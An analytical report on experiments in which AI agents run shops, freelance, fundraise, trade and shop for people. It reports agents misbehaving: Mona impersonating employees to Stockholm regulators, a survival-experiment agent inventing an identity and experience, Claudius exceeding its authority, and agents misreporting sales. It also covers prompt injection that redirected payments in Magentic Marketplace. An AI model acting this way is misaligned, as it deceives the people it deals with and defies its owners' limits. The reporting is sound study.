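How much money the business made is less clear, because Anthropic again published charts but no accounts. The only revenue figures in the text come from a message in which Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's sales of $408.75. The message listed progress towards a quarterly target of $15,000 as $2,649.20, with $12,287.25 to go, but the remainder should be $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is trivial for a shop of this size, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's own reports as accounts.

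Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company by then had seven agent-run machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Their sales totaled a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, before deducting the cost of stock and the fees Andon Labs charged for ordering and restocking.

Claudius was still easy to mislead. An engineer offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. It also believed one employee's claim that staff had elected a man named Mihir as chief executive, and the people running the project had to give the post back to Seymour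 Cash. In each case a person stepped in before any harm was done. Anthropic counts these interventions, along with deliveries and shelf-stacking, as part of the "great deal of human support" that the agents still needed.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff had lost interest in tricking Claudius, so Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. Their newsroom got a machine with a starting balance of $1,000, and a second agent served as chief executive.

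The reporters persuaded Claudius to give away its goods. According to Futurism, it ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the *Journal* as saying that the machine gave the PlayStation away.

This was a harsher test than ordinary trade because the customers' assignment was to break the shop. But such an agent on the open internet would meet similar people within days, and they would be less well-meaning. The case also suggests that human approval may not stop bad purchases. The rules of phase two required the agent to check with a person before every purchase, so unless the newsroom's machine worked differently, somebody approved buying the fish.

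### Was it the models or the procedures?

Claudius went from losing money to making some, but the profit chart can't show how much of that change came from Sonnet 4.5 being a better model than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time, and kept adjusting them throughout.

Anthropic says that making Claudius follow a routine was among the changes that helped most. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before it answered. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. Even a clever shopkeeper will lose money if it quotes a price for tungsten without checking what tungsten costs, as happened in phase one. Selling at a loss is much less likely when the stock list shows the purchase price. Adding Seymour Cash, another copy of the same model, to supervise Claudius did little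 good. Anthropic suggests this was because the two shared the same blind spots.

Two other changes would have improved the figures even if the software and models had stayed the same. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes because the lettering no longer had to be done elsewhere. Customers also got bored of haggling.

The best evidence that the model makes a difference comes from the simulation, where Andon Labs can change the model and keep the business the same. Grok 4.3 finished its year with $35, and Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. GPT-6 Sol made about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better tools don't explain differences of that size. Andon Labs also fits a line to the record scores over time and finds a rise of $822 a month, but this figure needs some care because record scores can only go up. Newer models often make less than older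 ones. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422.

The models probably did get better at the parts of shopkeeping that the simulation measures, such as finding a cheap supplier and staying on task for a year, and the procedures stopped particular losses. But by December 2025 neither the better models nor the procedures had fixed Claudius's readiness to believe and oblige whoever was talking to it, which Anthropic traces to training its models to be helpful. Claude Opus 5's $8.54 in refunds suggests that this trait can change with the model, though customers would hardly want the behaviour that replaced it. A cleaner test would run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones. Anthropic had the *Journal* try the set-ups of both phases, but this was not a controlled comparison, since the reporters were trying to get free goods.

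### Andon Market

Andon Labs started its next project because, by 2026, it thought vending machines had become too easy, according to a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. That assessment seems generous, because the best model makes a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could, and Claudius had needed rescuing a few months earlier.

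A shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. According to SFist (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told an agent named Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to create a shop there using the company's credit card. Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, and advertised for, interviewed and hired staff, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day.

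Lukas Petersson, one of the two founders of Andon Labs, says the company's shops have no human decision-makers. He told Fortune (2026) that in each one, a lead agent acts as chief executive and other agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. This fairly describes the daily running of the shop, and it gives the agents much more autonomy than in Project Vend, where a human had to approve every purchase. But people made the decisions that created the business. Andon Labs picked the site, committed to the rent and obtained the permits. It also employs the two shop assistants and guarantees their wages, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, so Luna can't leave them unpaid if the shop runs out of money, as an ordinary shop might.

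Reporters visited the shop in April. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes empty front windows, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many sizes and scents. Nothing had a price tag. To buy something, a customer picked up a corded phone and told Luna what it was, and Luna sent the transaction to an iPad. SFist guessed in *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) that most of the income would come from tourists interested in AI, who might buy a $28 mug.

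Luna was still open to deals, though less so than Claudius. It gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who promised a YouTube video about the shop, then refused an NBC reporter who tried to get a candle the same way.

Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name on the shop's thirteenth day, cited growing revenue, agreements with local artists and a book club, but conceded that curiosity about AI would not sustain the shop through a three-year lease. Growing revenue means little for a shop that had none two weeks earlier. Accounting Today put the early losses at about $13,000. New shops spend money on stock and fittings before they sell much, so a loss of that size in the first weeks doesn't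 prove that the shop will fail. The rent is a better guide to how much it has to earn.

### What the rent requires

Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month for the premises, or $250 a day over a 30-day month. The shop has to make that much gross margin (sales minus the cost of the goods) each day just to cover the premises, before any wages or inference costs.

If each $28 mug costs $14 to buy in, the shop must sell 18 mugs every day of the month to pay the rent. One assistant working eight hours a day at an assumed wage of $25 an hour adds $200 a day. The shop then needs $450 of gross margin a day, or 33 mugs. If everything it stocks has the same 50% margin, that means sales of about $900 a day.

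Andon Market's rent in Cow Hollow is 125 times the $2 a day charged for a vending machine in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation. The best model's profit for a simulated year, about $14,200 after inference cost, would cover less than two months of the shop's rent. Inference cost matters a lot when an agent does small jobs online, but it would be a minor expense here unless Luna uses far more inference than the simulated agents do. Andon Labs does not seem to have published Luna's inference cost or the shop's sales.

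Three years of rent come to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's $100,000 budget. Accounting Today describes the lease and the budget as separate commitments, so Andon Labs presumably pays the rent separately. If the rent does come out of the budget, rent alone would use it up in a little over 13 months.

None of this seems to trouble the owners. Andon Labs says the shop isn't a commercial venture and is meant to document how agents behave with real money. The shop's lead assistant told Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that they weren't pushing sales. This makes the shop a weaker test of whether an agent can support itself. An owner who needed the money would have put up a sign and price tags by the second day, or overruled Luna about the candles, but would probably also have closed the shop or chosen a cheaper street. High rent is only part of the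 problem, since several of the online businesses that agents started for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had no premises to pay for and still lost money.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the staff and orders the supplies, and human baristas make the coffee.

The first reports were positive. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* says the café earned 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* described the same café as apparently struggling to turn a profit. It had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening, but less than $5,000 of its original budget was left. The earlier figure must be sales, not profit, because a café that had made that much profit in two weeks would not have been running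 down its budget soon afterwards. The two accounts therefore roughly agree on sales. The café's early sales of about $330 a day were little more than a third of what Andon Market would need under the assumptions above, though the café's rent and wages are different.

Mona spent some of the budget on things the café could not use. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona then bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

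The routine that helped Claudius would not obviously have caught these mistakes. Mona could have checked the price and delivery time of 120 eggs, but it also needed to know what equipment the café had. The baristas knew that, but they found out about the order afterwards.

Andon Labs supplied Mona's premises and starting money, as it did for Luna. Mona had wide freedom over purchases and hiring, and by May it was spending money faster than the café earned it. The problem of whose name an agent acts in was more serious in Stockholm than in San Francisco. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators, using names that Andon Labs had no right to give it.

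## Can an agent earn its keep online?

An agent that works online needs no premises and nobody to carry boxes, so it avoids most of the costs that weighed on the shops. It still has to pay for itself. It breaks even when:

income = inference cost + hosting + fees + the value of human help

Income here means money that customers pay, so starting funds don't count. Hosting covers the server that runs the agent's scaffolding and any website the agent maintains. Fees go to marketplaces and payment companies. Human help counts as a cost even when the owner provides it for free, because leaving it out would overstate the agent's profit.

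Suppose an agent costs $20 a day in inference and hosting, and sells a $10 digital product on a site that keeps $1 of each sale. The agent earns $9 per sale, so it must make three sales a day to cover its costs. If its owner also spends 15 minutes a day answering complaints, and that time is valued at $40 an hour, the daily cost rises to $30 and the agent needs four sales.

Three or four sales a day sounds modest, but it is over a thousand a year, from strangers. An agent does have one advantage over a shopkeeper, which is that it can stop running between orders and use no model tokens while it waits. But looking for customers uses model tokens whether or not it finds any. (An agent that runs on a stolen API key escapes most of the bill, which is a matter for a later section.)

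### Told to earn or die

Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a 2026 experiment in which two agents were told they had to earn money to keep running. The opening message told each agent to make money "by any means necessary" and deposit it in a Bitcoin wallet. Every $100 deposited would buy another million model tokens, and an agent that ran out would "DIE". One agent learned that it had 10,000 tokens left and the other that it had a million, worth $1 and $100 at that price. Both started with no money but had a command line, web search, a tool for loading web pages, an email account and a wallet.

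None of the websites or people were real. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, generated the response to every command, search and email. It kept track of earlier responses so that a file the agent saved would still be there later. The post does not name the model that ran the agents.

Neither agent earned anything. Both looked at freelance jobs, rewards for reporting security flaws, paid surveys, sign-up bonuses and "faucets", which are sites that hand out tiny amounts of cryptocurrency. The agent with 10,000 model tokens kept calculating what it could still do with the tokens it had left, grouped its commands to save tokens, and gave up on anything that looked too long. The agent with a million tokens surveyed the options more thoroughly. It opened an account at a site called Bitfortip, set up a Bitcoin address for payouts, and submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip. That tip would have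 bought 100,000 more model tokens, but nobody had approved the answers when the run reached its limit of 50 turns.

The two agents also differed in what they would do for money. The poorer one kept reminding itself to stay within the law, and wrote near the end that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems". When a work platform asked the richer one for its real identity, it invented a name, date of birth, US address, phone number and education. It also made up an answer to a CAPTCHA, which the simulator rejected, and applied for a $120 spreadsheet job by claiming experience it could not back up.

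The agent with the larger budget was less honest, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, and the post describes the study as exploratory. Both agents also decided within a few turns that they were in a simulation. Adding a line to the instructions saying that everything was real made a later agent more suspicious, if anything. An agent that thinks the work platform is fake may lie to it more readily than to a real one, or may act honest because it suspects it is being graded.

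The zero earnings are weak evidence too, because the clients, like RepliBench's simulated donors, had no real money to spend. The agents' choices are more informative. Apart from the freelance jobs and security rewards, they mostly went for things that pay very little to anyone who turns up. An agent in an earlier trial run had a better idea and emailed website owners to offer them an audit for $75. (An agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry tested, whose losses come up later, also earned nothing.)

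### T-shirts and charity in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have had real customers and donors. The project, run by AI Digest, gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat room, and lets the public watch. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the chat room was full of humans during the first month.

In the summer of 2025, the organisers told the agents to open merchandise stores and said that the store with the most profit would win. The agents used Printful, a company that prints goods to order, so they held no stock. AI Village's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a post in the voice of one of the competitors, gives the results:

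| Agent | Profit | Orders | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | 24 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | 8 | $8.50 |
| o3 | $39 | 8 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | 4 | $5.50 |

Together the four stores made $255 on 44 orders. The organisers took these figures from the agents' Printful accounts, so they almost certainly leave out inference cost. Opus's winning profit would have kept it running for about six days at the $20 a day assumed above. Gemini's store made $22 and was open for at least 13 days, which would have cost at least $260.

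None of the agents had much idea how its business was doing. Opus misread its dashboard and believed it had far more orders than it did, while Gemini thought it had sold nothing. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) also reports that the agents misunderstood Printful's interface and put T-shirts on sale in only one size. They discovered this after the contest and spent two days struggling to fix it. Still, the agents sold to real people, and these models are now more than a year old. Some of the buyers were probably viewers who had been following the agents, and a store without an audience would not have had those customers.

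The Village's fundraising brought in more. In spring 2025, four agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 spent 38 days raising money for charity through Twitter and direct messages. They collected $1,984, or about $52 a day ($13 per agent), with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. According to AI Digest's summary, which was written by a language model and is marked as possibly inaccurate, the agents struggled with email forms and file sharing and tended to write coordination documents when they should have been fundraising.

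In April 2026 AI Digest set the same goal for newer agents, and left out some of the Village's agents to keep the comparison fair. The newer agents raised less money, as the title of AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) states. *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, a post by the agent gemini-3-1-pro, gives an interim count of $320 from 12 human donors. For weeks the agents had celebrated beating the previous year's result, because they had found a page showing $232 and mistaken it for the full 2025 total, until an organiser corrected them.

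AI Digest's account suggests why the newer models did no better at this, despite being more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gathered hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 had barely ten in 2026. By then there were also social sites for agents, and the Village's agents did most of their promotion there, to other AIs, which rarely have money to give. The public may also have been less curious the second time.

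The agents in the Village had a little human help. The organisers chose the goals, suggested picking a well-known charity, checked the accounts and corrected the record. The donations went to the charities, so none of this money could have paid for the agents' inference.

### When somebody else finds the donors

Fundraising goes very differently when the agent doesn't have to find people to ask, as an experiment by the University of Oxford, UK AISI and other institutions shows. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus for taking part in a study. Each person had a text conversation, typically for about ten minutes, and then chose how much of the £1 to give to Save the Children. The researchers randomly assigned 1,528 people to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 to an AI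 that chatted about something neutral. None of the participants learned whether their partner was human.

The canvassers were strong competition for Claude. They came from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

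Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with a margin of about 3.4 pence either way. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

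An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be good at raising money, so fundraising needed its own test. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money. But the AI's effects on people's opinions did not correlate with its effects on their actions.

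The £1 experiment is weak evidence about whether an agent could earn a living. Participants gave away part of a small bonus the researchers had just given them, and most would have known the charity. AppcoUK's real donors gave about £36 each on average over those seven years, and the experiment did not test whether Claude could persuade anyone to give that much. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect of either Claude or the canvassers on donations.

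The larger cost was recruiting people to talk to. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of one person's time cost around £2, and Claude raised an extra 21 pence in that time. An agent that had to pay people that rate to listen would lose money. The Village's agents in 2026 had to find their own listeners, and they had found 12 donors at the interim count.

The money went to Save the Children, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would respond if an agent asked for money to pay its own server bill.

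### Doing freelance jobs

Freelance work looks more promising, since clients on sites such as Upwork are already looking to pay someone. The main test of whether agents can do such work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 jobs that freelancers were paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median job took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the total for all the jobs was $143,991.

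The agent gets the client's brief and input files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators compare each piece with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of jobs on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

That rate has risen quickly. The best agent at the launch in October 2025 managed 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

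Part of the rise up to July came from spending more on each attempt. At launch, an agent could spend at most $30 per job. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The testers had also added a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The newer scores are still fair because a real agent could do the same, but it would have to pay for the extra work itself.

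The July limit for Fable 5 is $150 per job, three quarters of the median job's $200 price. An agent that delivers acceptable work 41.3% of the time, and gets nothing for the rest, earns an average of about $83 per $200 job attempted. To make a profit, it must keep its inference cost below $83 per job, before any fees. Most runs presumably cost less than $150, because the testers set the limit high enough for most jobs to finish under it, so some agents may already be profitable. But the margin is narrow enough that the price of model tokens determines whether they are.

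An agent could improve its odds by taking only the jobs that agents do best, which are sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and looking up data. Agents do worst at jobs with many files that have to be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house. An agent that sold only logos would probably fail less than 59% of the time. But the test uses prices that clients paid to humans, and those prices are unlikely to hold when clients can run the same model themselves for the cost of inference.

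An agent would also do better if it could tell its good work from its bad work and send only the good. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while humans put it at 6.25%. For one architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file, as a paying client would.

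### Why finishing a $500 job is not earning $500

Scale Labs reports "dollars earned", the total price of the jobs an agent completed to standard, though no client actually pays the agent. In early 2025, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer similarly credited models with the prices clients had paid human programmers for freelance jobs. These figures are a reasonable measure of the work's value, but they leave out most of the business of freelancing.

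They also leave out the cost of failure. A second Scale Labs measure, "cost savings", counts a failed job as a saving of zero, but an agent that pays for its own inference would lose money on that job because it would earn no fee.

An agent needs a client before it can earn money from freelance work. A new freelancer with no reviews may send many proposals before one succeeds, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't test this stage. It also excludes jobs that need direct contact with the client, so the agent never has to clarify a vague brief or talk someone out of a bad idea. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this test and two others are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that an agent could do all the work of a profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real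 work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the model that leads the Remote Labor Index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

An agent also needs someone to hold its account. The work platform in the survival experiment asked for a real name, and the agent could only make one up. In practice, a person would usually lend the agent their own account, and the client would pay that person and complain to them about bad work.

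A rough calculation for a $500 job shows how much this can matter. It uses the November success rate and the July spending limit for Fable 5. The other figures are assumptions: a 10% platform fee, twenty proposals at $1 each to win one job, and half an hour of human help at $40 an hour.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of the job | $500 |
| After the platform fee | $450 |
| Average payment, if the client accepts 41.3% of jobs and pays nothing for the rest | $186 |
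| Less inference cost of doing the job | −$150 |
| Less the cost of twenty proposals | −$20 |
| Less half an hour of human help | −$20 |
| **Average result per job** | **−$4** |

The result depends heavily on the inference cost. If the job cost $50 instead of $150, the agent would make about $96. With the July success rate of 15.8%, it would lose money even at $50. So the best agents have gone from well below break-even on this kind of work a year ago to somewhere around it now, provided a person lends them the account and clients keep paying what they paid humans.

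The calculation also assumes that failed jobs don't make it harder for the agent to win new ones. A freelancer whose clients rejected 59% of the work would soon have bad reviews and would need to send many more than twenty proposals to win the next job.

### Trading

An agent that trades doesn't need to find clients, because anyone can place an order in a market. But it does need capital, and with less capital it needs a higher return to cover its running costs. At $20 a day, an agent costs $7,300 a year to run. To cover that, it would need an annual return of 73% on $10,000, or 730% on $1,000.

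Contests in which models trade real money are poor evidence of whether any model can earn its keep this way, unless the organisers design them to separate skill from luck. If six agents traded at random, each with an even chance of making a profit, at least one would profit about 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). To show skill, the same model would have to trade many times, in both rising and falling markets, and earn more than it would have by buying the same assets and holding them.

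## How well do agents buy and bargain with other people's money?

People who give an agent a payment card usually want help with tasks such as buying a television or getting a fair price for an old bicycle, and few expect it to earn a living. The owner supplies the money and pays for inference, so whether the agent can support itself matters less than whether it buys what the owner wanted at a good price. The payments industry uses the term "agentic commerce" for trade in which an AI agent chooses, negotiates or pays on someone else's behalf.

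### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let agents trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in Slack, where a program gave them turns at random. Once the market opened, employees could not approve deals or correct their agents. A week later, they brought in the goods and exchanged them.

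This is level 3, the most autonomous, on Mao and colleagues' scale. But the agents never handled the money. Anthropic settled up afterwards by giving each person gift cards worth $100, plus what their agent had sold and minus what it had bought. An agent could commit its owner to a bad purchase, but it could not send a payment to an invented account like the one Claudius had told its customers to pay.

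The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. They had listed more than 500 items, so most went unsold. The employees rated the deals at around 4, the fairest point on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other).

Some of the oddest results arose because the agents knew so little about their owners. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human. The false claim did no harm, but an agent that invented details about the condition of a bicycle would cause a dispute.

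### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods, but varied the models. It used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

| Run | Models | Visible to employees | Goods exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
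| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Employees did not know which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey. Because Haiku was assigned at random in runs B and C, a difference between the employees who got it and those who did not is good evidence about the models.

In those runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person in run A took part in about 5.4 deals, counting both sales and purchases. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. In the most striking case, one seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

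People in run A averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, having Opus instead of Haiku was worth about $14 per person in better prices over the week. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus also picked better opportunities.

The price advantage comes at the expense of the person on the other side. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel and the price rises by about 23 cents. Both would then be paying for a more expensive model to get roughly the old prices. The extra deals might be a real gain, but Opus agents could have taken some of them from Haiku agents. Run A, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the four-run average of about 196, so that run shows no sign that Opus increases the total number of deals.

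Telling an agent how to bargain made much less difference than the choice of model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining effect was small enough to be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. In one of the Opus-only runs, it talked the seller of the folding bike down from $75 to $65.

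### Whether people noticed

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The fairness ratings are the stronger evidence. Someone whose broken bike sells for $38 has no obvious reason to complain, because they can't tell from the deal that another agent would have got $65.

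The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four runs. Twenty-eight of them had been represented by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. This difference could be chance, but with so few people, the usual statistical test would not have detected a preference for Opus unless at least 20 had shared it. Many of them may still have sensed that one result was better, so the experiment shows only that the disadvantage was hard to see.

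The participants were also colleagues trading small things with one another, and one specifically asked his agent to be nice and not haggle. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A used-car dealer's agent would have more money at stake and more reason to exploit a weak opponent.

### Magentic Marketplace

Sellers do try to exploit buyers in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation built by researchers at Microsoft and one at Arizona State University. Both the customers and the businesses use agents. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. A business's agent answers questions and makes offers. The customers want either Mexican food or a building contractor, and all details of the customers and businesses are invented. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

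Each customer wants one to three products and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. Bansal and colleagues score a purchase like this:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value of a successful order is twice the average price of the products in it. Suppose a customer wants live music and a plate of flautas (rolled, fried tortillas) that costs $11 on average, so the order is worth $22. An agent that buys the plate for $10 from a restaurant with live music scores 12. If it buys the same plate for $10 from a restaurant without music, it scores −10, because the order counts as worthless. This is harsher than real life, where most people would still get some value from the food, but it makes careless buying easy to detect.

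When the researchers gave agents the three businesses that best matched the request, the best models came close to the highest possible score. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. The leading companies' models still beat a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes regardless of features, so talking to the sellers helped.

### More choice, worse purchases

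Agents did worse when they had more search results. When the number of results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may have been capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but did not buy better as a result.

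One likely cause is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. In a test with three competing offers, where an even split would have been 33% each, models chose the first 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. If an agent contacts more unsuitable businesses, the first offer is more likely to come from one of them.

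The 100% figure may be less serious than it sounds. In a related test of the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one, and a person in a hurry might do the same. The drop in scores with longer lists is better evidence that taking the first offer costs money, although the experiment does not separate that effect from confusion caused by having more to read.

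If buyers' agents take the first acceptable offer, sellers would compete on speed, because a restaurant gains more by replying one second sooner than by improving its food or lowering its price.

### What sellers could get away with

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, such as a Michelin listing. Others invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The rest used prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions.

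The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, though the strongest prompt injection moved some of Gemini's payments to the dishonest restaurant. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments. Fake awards and reviews, which take no technical skill to produce, also worked on the small models.

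Together with Project Deal, this suggests that the choice of model matters a lot to the person whose money the agent spends. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate but also among the quickest to accept a first offer, so a model that resists manipulation does not necessarily compare offers carefully. These models are now at least a year old, but Bansal and colleagues published the simulation's code, so anyone can repeat the tests with newer ones.

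### Visa's shopping test

A more recent test covers an earlier stage of the purchase, when the customer doesn't yet know exactly what they want. In November 2026, Visa (2026) published results for 22 models from 12 companies. Each model attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. In one task, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The agent has to ask questions to find out that the customer also has a budget, plays games, and needs a particular video format for family recordings.

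In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), an AI agent shops for a customer played by another AI agent, which volunteers some information and gives the rest only when asked. To pass, the shopping agent must uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which is to buy nothing if no product fits. A lucky guess counts as a failure.

The models passed 57.2% of the runs. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Roberts reports that versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse tied for first place, with Claude third at 76% and an OpenAI model sixth at 64%. Asking questions paid off. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. The five most expensive models to run passed 67.1%, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest. (The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」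 測試通過率平均僅有五成* gives slightly lower figures, with 56.6% of runs passed, but the difference is too small to matter.)

For someone lending an agent a card, the type of failure matters more than the pass rate. An agent that gives up wastes some time, while one that buys the wrong laptop spends money. In 54% of the failed runs, the agent bought something anyway:

42.8% × 54% ≈ 23%

About 23% of all runs ended in an unjustified purchase. The share that ended with the wrong product may be lower, because some agents may have bought a suitable product without asking enough questions to know it was suitable. If every passing run had ended in a purchase, unjustified purchases would make up 29% of all purchases. The actual share is higher, because some passing runs correctly ended without a purchase.

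### Passing once and passing every time

Under RepliBench's pass@10, a model passes a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A shopping agent needs to get the purchase right the first time, because the first attempt charges the card. Visa therefore also measured how often a model passed the same task in all three attempts, which happened in 34.2% of cases.

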